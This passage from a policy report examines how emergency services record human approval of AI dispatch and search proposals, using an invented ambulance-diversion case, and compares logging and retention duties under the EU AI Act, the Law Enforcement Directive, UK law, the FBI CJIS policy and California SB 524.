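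An acceptance rate cannot show whether a dispatcher is exercising judgement. Suppose two dispatchers each receive 100 proposals, five of which are bad, and each accepts 95. The first rejects the five bad ones, while the second rejects five good ones and accepts all the bad ones. Every approval has a name and a time beside it in both cases, so a reviewer has to examine the proposals to tell the dispatchers apart.

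A service could measure the program's influence by copying part of the Swedish design. On a small random share of low-risk decisions, it could hide the suggestion until the dispatcher had chosen, then compare the two. This would show how often staff reach the same answer independently, but not what happened in any particular disputed case.

### What an approval record can hold

In an invented example, Ambulance 6 is driving to a man who has fallen at home when a woman rings because she is struggling to breathe. The software proposes diverting the ambulance to her, and a dispatcher named Khan accepts. The man lies on his floor for another two hours, and his family complains. The shortest possible record would be "Khan, 02:17:14, accepted". A fuller one might contain the following:

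| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority | Khan's own login; in charge of Desk 3 since 01:50; may divert any ambulance that has not reached its patient, and may refuse any proposal |
| Information displayed | "Breathing difficulty" for the woman and "fall" for the man; a note that he takes blood thinners was in his call record, which Khan had last opened at 01:55, before the note arrived |
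| Age of the data | Position of Ambulance 6: 20 seconds old; position of Ambulance 9: four minutes old |
| Time available | Proposal appeared at 02:17:10; accepted after four seconds; three other proposals waiting |
| Alternatives | Ambulance 9, free, estimated two minutes further from the woman |
| Edits | None |
| Reason | None requested |
| Resulting order | Ambulance 6 acknowledged the new address at 02:17:31 |

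As with police commanders, a name alone does not show what authority its holder had, and it may not be the name of the person who gave the approval. SECAmb tells dispatchers to log in to all systems under their own profiles and to repeat the handover process whenever they leave the desk. Otherwise, a colleague covering a break could approve a diversion under Khan's name.

The position data was four minutes old, so the family could ask for Ambulance 9's GPS track to see whether it had moved closer to the woman in that time. If it had, it could have gone to her and left Ambulance 6 to continue to the man. The error would then lie mainly in the software's information, as in London, although a reviewer could still ask whether the screen showed Khan how old the position was.

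The time a dispatcher takes to approve a change is a reason to look more closely at the decision, but it doesn't measure how much thought went into it. Khan's four-second approval may not have been careless. Khan might have spent the previous minute listening to the woman's call and decided to divert Ambulance 6 before the software proposed it. The control room's recordings and the log of which calls Khan opened could support that explanation. A dispatcher who waited 40 seconds might have spent them talking to someone else.

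Edits are usually better evidence, because a person has to notice something before changing it. If Khan had accepted the diversion and added Ambulance 9 to the man's call, it would be hard to argue that Khan had forgotten him. A reason given at the time in Khan's own words would also help. Even the full record cannot prove that Khan read what was on the screen. A click is therefore weak evidence of human oversight where the law requires it for such software.

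### Approval before, by rule or afterwards

Asking a person to approve every dispatch takes time. According to CONFIRE's *911 Call-Processing Workshop*, when a human dispatcher checks the address, the type of call and the recommendation, 90% of calls are assigned their first unit within 72 seconds of entering the dispatch queue, compared with 9 seconds for automatic dispatch. About 62% of the agency's emergency calls already go out automatically, under a rule that someone approved in advance.

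| When people exercise control | Example | Delay before a unit is assigned | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | CONFIRE dispatcher approves the recommendation | Up to 72 seconds for 90% of calls | Approval can become routine |
| In advance, by standing rule | CONFIRE automatic dispatch | Up to 9 seconds for 90% of calls | The rule may act on wrong data |
| Afterwards | SECAmb auditors examine dispatchers' work | None | The action has already happened |

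The gap of 63 seconds probably overstates what automation would save, because the calls left to people may be harder. CONFIRE estimates that automating every dispatch could cut the figure for all calls combined by up to 27 seconds, from 36 to 9. In England, SECAmb hoped that automatic dispatch would cut the time to allocate crews to Category 2 calls, its second most urgent kind, by a minute. HTN's *South East Coast Ambulance Service progress on data platform, cloud, AI, auto-dispatch* reports that it had achieved a reduction of 11 seconds. Even a few seconds can matter in a cardiac arrest, but they have to be weighed against the errors a person would have caught.

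With a standing rule, a person decides in advance how calls will be handled. NHS England, in a specification for ambulance software, asks for automatic dispatch of the nearest available ambulance to Category 1 and 2 calls. This depends on accurate data about where ambulances are and whether they are available, which London's system often got wrong. A careful service would add a condition, for example that the vehicle's position must be less than a minute old, and pass the call to a dispatcher if it is not met. As with the thresholds in the flood rescue example, the log should show which version of the rule applied and who set it. It should also name the person on duty who could have suspended it.

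CONFIRE's staff look at the relevant information after an automatic dispatch, when they may still be able to redirect the crew. An audit happens too late for that, but it can examine decisions that nobody complained about. SECAmb's *Dispatch Audit Policy Procedure* (2024) requires auditors to work at least one dispatch shift a month, which makes them more likely to know what a reasonable person could notice in four seconds. They must also take part in periodic "levelling" exercises to keep audits fair and balanced, and a lead auditor checks a sample of the work of staff for whom auditing is a major part of the job.

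The best choice depends partly on how easily someone can undo the action. Shi and DiFranzo recommend human checks before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where the action affects other people. A control room can turn an ambulance round by radio, so it is often sensible to dispatch it by rule and review the details a minute later. Most search plans can wait 72 seconds, and pulling a team out of a half-searched wood is harder to undo because the team may lose its place and the missing person may be getting colder.

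### Recording disagreement fairly

Many systems ask for a reason only when someone overrides the software, which arguably penalises disagreement. Accepting a suggestion takes one click, while refusing takes several and produces a list that a manager can use against the dispatcher. After a bad outcome, a dispatcher who rejected the advice has a written reason that others can criticise, whereas a colleague who accepted equally bad advice has only a timestamp and can blame the software. Staff who understand this will probably accept more suggestions, including some that they doubt.

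A review of overrides, such as a table of reasons for bypassing the prompt, leaves out the calls where dispatchers followed it. At CONFIRE in April 2026, dispatchers followed the prompt and transferred 679 calls to the nurse line. Nurses returned 14 of these as emergencies during the assessment and recommended an emergency response for another 89 at the end of it, so about 15% of the accepted prompts led back to an emergency response. These transfers were not necessarily mistakes, since identifying such patients is part of the nurse's job, but anyone who wants to know whether the prompt is safe has to study them.

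There is a practical argument for requiring reasons only for overrides. Overrides are less common than acceptances, and they often reflect information that the software lacks, such as a road closure. Requiring a reason for every decision would also take too long. If a control room handles 500 proposals in a shift, overrides 50 of them and needs ten seconds to record each reason, explaining only the overrides takes about 8 minutes in total, while explaining every decision takes 83. Staff would soon give "agree with recommendation" as the reason for most acceptances.

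A fairer system would automatically save the same information for acceptances and overrides, including what was on the screen, the alternatives and the outcome. It would prompt dispatchers to explain the overrides and a random 50 of the 450 acceptances, which would take about 17 minutes across the control room. It could also prompt for a reason whenever someone accepts a proposal with a warning, such as low confidence or an old vehicle position. Dispatchers should be able to give the reason aloud, or after the urgent work is over, in which case the record should show the later time.

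Managers should not judge individuals by their number of overrides. In Copenhagen, a dispatcher who dismissed an alert was usually right, because more than four in five alerts were false. In Sweden, overriding the advice made the choice worse on average. The same override rate could reflect good judgement with one program and poor judgement with another. A service can tell which only if it also checks what happened after people agreed with the program.

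## What the law requires police and emergency services to log

Unless a law requires a full approval record, the control room that diverted Ambulance 6 could keep only "Khan, 02:17:14, accepted". The closest law is the European Union's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and point 5(d) covers software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or sets their priority. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a program that grades calls to 112, the European emergency number, and routes responders. Software that diverts an ambulance is clearly high-risk under this point.

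The Act divides duties between a provider, which develops and supplies the system, and a deployer, which uses it. An ambulance service that buys a dispatch program is normally a deployer. The logging duties do not apply until December 2027.

### What the AI Act requires in a log

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose.

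Suppose a search planner's log contains only this:

- 14:02:07, proposal 8841 issued, planner version 4.2
- 14:04:12, proposal 8841 accepted

A provider could notice from thousands of such entries that commanders had begun rejecting most proposals, which might reveal a fault. But the family of the man in the first example could not learn from them that a phone call prompted Team 3's move to the river, or who agreed to it.

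Article 12 can be read as requiring more. If a program moves teams in response to reports, nobody can trace how it worked without knowing which report it used. This is a good argument for logging the trigger, but a weaker one for logging the approver, because the approver's identity is not part of how the software functions.

The rest of the article also weakens the argument. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These include the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result, which are roughly a trigger and an approver. Because the legislators required these details for biometric identification but not for dispatch, a court could infer that they left them out for dispatch deliberately. Until a court or a technical standard settles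 the point, a provider could plausibly claim that the two-line log complies.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The dispatch trials give reason to doubt how well such oversight works in practice. The article does not require anyone to record who accepted a proposal. It does require two people to confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law may waive this for police where the check is deemed disproportionate.

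The deployer's duties help a reviewer a little more. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an ambulance service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A service that wants to prove it has done so will probably keep a roster. A reviewer could often work out who approved a change by comparing the roster with login times, unless someone was covering for a colleague under that colleague's name. The service must also ensure that the input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose, and vehicle positions that are four minutes old might not be.

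### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Providers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period.

The phrase "under their control" could leave one record split between two organisations. If a search planner runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold the scores and rejected routes while the police hold the logins and clicks. Each must keep its own part, but neither article requires a common reference number to link them, so a force should require one in the contract.

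Six months is also short compared with how long reviews take. If a search fails on 3 March 2028, a deployer that treats the minimum as its rule could delete the log on 3 September. In the Manchester case, the Force Duty Officer gave his first witness statement two and a half years after the attack. A period "appropriate to the intended purpose" is arguably much longer for software that affects whether people live, but a service would have to adopt that reading before it deletes its logs. NARU requires ambulance commanders' log books to be kept for at least 25 years, so the paper record of a decision could outlast the software record of the proposal behind it by more than 24 years.

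### Whether search planning counts as dispatch

The Act's duties matter for replanning only if the planning software is high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and they are still a draft. Courts will ultimately decide what the Act means.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), emergency first response services may include organisations that provide search, rescue and evacuation. Each country's law decides which bodies count. The draft's examples, and similar ones in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, suggest the following results for the kinds of software that commanders might use:

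| Software | Probable result | Closest example from the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends that a commander send Team 3 to the river | High-risk | Wildfire software that clearly recommends how to allocate staff, although people still decide |
| Combines reports from searchers, drones and robots on a commander's screen, without ranking anything | Exempt | A display of where casualties are |
| Predicts which streets will flood, with no link to dispatch | Not high-risk | General disaster forecasting |
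| Maps where burglaries are likely, without assessing individuals | Not high-risk | Crime prediction by location |
| Schedules patrol shifts | Not high-risk | Administrative software |

Ordinary patrol planning therefore seems to fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, even when it determines which neighbourhoods officers visit. Search planning is harder to classify, because none of the draft's examples under point 5(d) involves moving a team that is already searching. Excluding such moves would be hard to defend, since a wrong move halfway through a search can do as much harm as a wrong order at the start. The draft also describes the decision at stake as when or where to send responders, which would include moving Team 3 to the river. A supplier could still argue that "dispatch" means the first order to attend and that later moves are management of the incident. Under that reading, the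 Act would cover the original order but no later change of plan.

A supplier might instead claim the exemption for preparatory tasks. The European Commission would exempt a program that interprets weather risks before a probable emergency to help commanders place firefighters in advance, since analysts and the competent commander evaluate and confirm the result. Commanders also confirm search proposals, but their confirmation can't be enough on its own, because people make the decisions in the high-risk wildfire example too. It seems to matter more whether the software supplies background for a later assessment or recommends a particular deployment.

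A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include predicting a person's location or movements. Using a woman's age and dementia to estimate where she had gone, as the planner in the care home example did, looks like profiling even though the purpose was to rescue her. If it is, a planner within point 5(d) that did the same would be high-risk even if it only coloured the map and left every recommendation to the commander.

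The European Commission places gunshot detection systems outside the Act's law enforcement category because they detect sounds and not people, but they may still fall within point 5(d), a separate category. Under the Commission's draft, point 5(d) covers a system that detects a need for responders without an emergency call if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send them. This would probably cover a sensor that automatically sends the nearest patrol car, but not one that only alerts an analyst.

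### The move to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The EU attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance, which had made the burden heavier than expected.

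If a dispatch program is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If someone dies during a search in 2029, the police may therefore have had no duty under the Act to keep the planner's log.

The exception also gives version records a legal use. If a supplier adds drones to its planner in 2028, or retrains the model on a new kind of search, someone will have to decide whether that was a significant change in design. If it was, the duties would apply up to two years and eight months earlier. Without a record of each version and the reasons for it, a police force would have little basis for disputing the supplier's view.

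### What a person can demand

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Other EU or national laws may restrict this right.

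The man who lay on his floor after Ambulance 6 turned away seems to qualify for an explanation under Article 86. The service might tell him that its software proposed sending the ambulance to a woman who was struggling to breathe, and that a dispatcher agreed. That explanation covers the trigger but leaves out the unread note about his blood thinners and the old position of Ambulance 9. He could argue that both were main elements of the decision, but only if he already knew about them, because Article 86 does not entitle him to the log or to Khan's name.

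The right also has gaps where replanning is most likely to cause a dispute. It belongs to the person subject to the decision, so the relatives of someone who has died may have to rely on an inquest or a complaint instead. It also covers only decisions based on the software's output. If a commander rejects a proposal to search the river and a man drowns there, the decision to stay in the park arguably rests on the commander's judgement alone, so the right would not require an explanation.

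The 2026 amendment did not change the right to an explanation in Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The right therefore started 16 months before the duty to keep the logs that would support an explanation. Its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then either.

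People also need to know that software was involved before they can ask about it. Under Article 26, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. For police use, the European Commission's text refers instead to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets countries delay or withhold information to protect an investigation or public security.

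### Logs of who looked at personal data

The Law Enforcement Directive is the EU's data protection law for police and other criminal justice bodies. EU countries had to put it into national law by May 2018, so its logging duty is much older than the AI Act's. Article 25 requires automated systems to log the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the date, time and justification and, as far as possible, who was responsible. Some older systems had until May 2023 to comply, and in exceptional cases until May 2026.

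This helps with provenance. In the care home search, such a log could show that a detective opened the woman's file at 17:50 and changed it at 18:05, and a reviewer could check whether the change mentioned the pond. It would not record that Team 2 left the park, because moving a team does not involve consulting or altering personal data. The justification it requires is also narrower than a commander's reason, since "missing-person inquiry" explains why the detective opened the file but not why anyone searched the gardens.

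The United Kingdom copied these rules into its Data Protection Act 2018, then removed the duty to log a justification through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Police systems must still log the date and time and, as far as possible, the person's identity. The government gave two main reasons for the change. Logged justifications do little to catch misuse, because an officer who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity is unlikely to type an honest reason. Officers also have to stop and type the reason, because software can't easily supply it automatically. The government estimated that the change would save 1.5 million hours of police time a year, worth £42.8 million. That is about ten hours a year for each of roughly 150,000 officers.

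Critics, including the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, replied that police use of data needed more accountability, not less. They pointed to the Metropolitan Police's investigation of more than 100 officers and staff over access to files about Sarah Everard, whom a serving officer had murdered in 2021.

The Everard case partly supports both sides. The 2025 Act still requires logs to record identity and time, which are enough to list who opened a file. But a recorded reason makes that list easier to check. If an officer enters "missing-person search" and no search was under way, the false entry is itself evidence. An honest reason can also protect an officer who had a legitimate purpose but has forgotten it two years later. Forces could keep much of this benefit with less work for officers by having the software attach the number of the officer's current incident and ask for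 a typed reason only when there isn't one. The Act does not prevent this.

The National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a covenant in 2023 that commits British police forces to use AI lawfully and transparently, and to be able to explain it and answer for it. The covenant is not legislation, and it does not list the fields that a log of an AI-assisted decision should contain. Individual forces add their own conditions, as Derbyshire did for Copilot.

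### American audit records and AI-written reports

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The nearest national rules on police logs are in the FBI's CJIS Security Policy, which binds agencies and contractors that handle criminal justice information from the FBI's systems, such as criminal histories and fingerprint records. Each audit record must establish six things:

- what type of event occurred;
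- when it occurred;
- where it occurred;
- the source of the event;
- its outcome;
- the identity of any people or other entities associated with it.

This resembles a replan record, but the policy is meant for computer security. Typical events are logins, attempts to open files and changes to a user's permissions. The "source" of an event might be a terminal or program, whereas the trigger for a change of plan might be a caller by the river. If a planning program handled FBI data, its log might show that a lieutenant's account opened a record at 20:16 and that the system allowed it. An agency could start by logging every accepted proposal in the same format, which would take little extra work, but it would have to add the reason and the approver's command role.

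California's SB 524 deals directly with AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a dispute over Draft One, a product from Axon, which supplies many American police forces with body cameras. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model uses the transcript to write a draft report. The officer fills in gaps, edits the text and signs it. Axon designed Draft One not to keep the original draft.

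The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised this design in July 2025. If a report states that a suspect reached for a weapon and the video shows otherwise, the defence will want to know whether the software or the officer added the claim. With only the final text, nobody can tell, and the officer can blame the software. The foundation also quoted an Axon product manager as saying that the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, had told police that they would not accept reports written with AI, partly because of the missing drafts.

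Axon's position has some merit, because officers who write their own reports do not normally save each version, they swear only to the signed report, and the original recording still exists. But an officer's rough draft is in the officer's own words, whereas a language model's draft is closer to a statement by someone else that the officer has adopted, perhaps without reading it closely. The recording can show that a sentence is false, but not where the sentence came from.

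Under SB 524, an official report written wholly or partly with AI must say so, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio used to create the report. The law also restricts what suppliers can do with the information that police give them.

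SB 524 covers reports, not operational plans. If a California sergeant accepts a program's proposal to move a search team and later uses Draft One to describe the search, this law requires the agency to keep the draft description but not the proposal. The law is still a useful model because its structure would also suit changes of plan. The program's proposal corresponds to the first draft, the commander's order to the signed report, and the caller's recording to the camera footage. A legislature could extend the law to cover replanning without inventing a new kind of record.

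### Keeping, disclosing and protecting the record

These laws set such different retention periods that some records of a single search could be deleted while others remain. The CJIS Security Policy requires agencies to keep audit records for at least one year, and longer if they still need them. California requires agencies to keep a report's first draft for as long as they keep the report. The Law Enforcement Directive sets no fixed retention period for the logs it requires.

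Criminal procedure can require more. In England and Wales, a code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires police to record and retain material that may be relevant to a criminal investigation. They must keep it at least until the case ends. If someone is convicted, they must normally keep it until that person leaves custody or until six months after the conviction, whichever is later. But a missing-person search may not begin as a criminal investigation, so the planner's log could already have been deleted if police discover eight months later that someone killed the missing person.

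*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires American prosecutors to give the defence evidence in the state's possession that is favourable to the accused, but this does not help if the evidence no longer exists. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that failing to preserve potentially useful evidence does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. Automatic deletion on a schedule would rarely count as bad faith, although state law may offer more protection. Defendants face the same difficulty in getting access to gunshot sensor logs.

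Keeping every record for longer would also mean holding sensitive information for longer. A full replan record can contain a missing woman's diagnosis, a caller's address and the minute-by-minute positions of officers. A sensible compromise would be to delete routine entries on a schedule and have the software suspend deletion whenever an operation ends in a death, a serious injury, an arrest or a complaint. Deletion should also be suspended after unsuccessful searches, since their consequences may not be known for months.

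The Law Enforcement Directive lets police use Article 25 logs only for checking that data processing was lawful, self-monitoring, keeping data secure, and criminal proceedings. Self-monitoring includes internal discipline, so officers and dispatchers have an interest in the log too. The list doesn't mention inquests or families' complaints, which is a good reason to keep a replan record separate from the data-access log.

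The AI Act classes AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk in its own right (Annex III, point 4(b)). The European Commission's draft gives the example of a system that marks workers down for declining tasks. A program that scored dispatchers by how often they overrode its suggestions would be very similar. The draft treats a system used only to meet an external legal duty, such as logging transactions, as outside point 4(b), as long as the employer does not also use it to evaluate staff. A clear legal duty to log changes of plan could therefore protect dispatchers better than a voluntary log whose purpose managers can change. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

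The following table compares what each law requires for a single AI-assisted change of plan.

| Law | What changed? | What triggered it? | Who approved it? | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably a logged event, if the software is high-risk | Only on a broad reading of "traceability" | Not required for dispatch or search | Six months |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 | Only changes to personal data | The justification for consulting or disclosing data, not for moving a team | The person who used the data, as far as possible | None set |
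| UK Data Protection Act, after the 2025 change | Only changes to personal data | No justification required | The person who used the data, as far as possible | None set |
| FBI CJIS Security Policy | Computer events in systems that handle FBI data | The technical source of the event | The user's identity, not their command role | One year |
| California SB 524 | The AI draft and the final report, not the plan | Video or audio used for the report | The officer who used the AI and signed the report | As long as the report |
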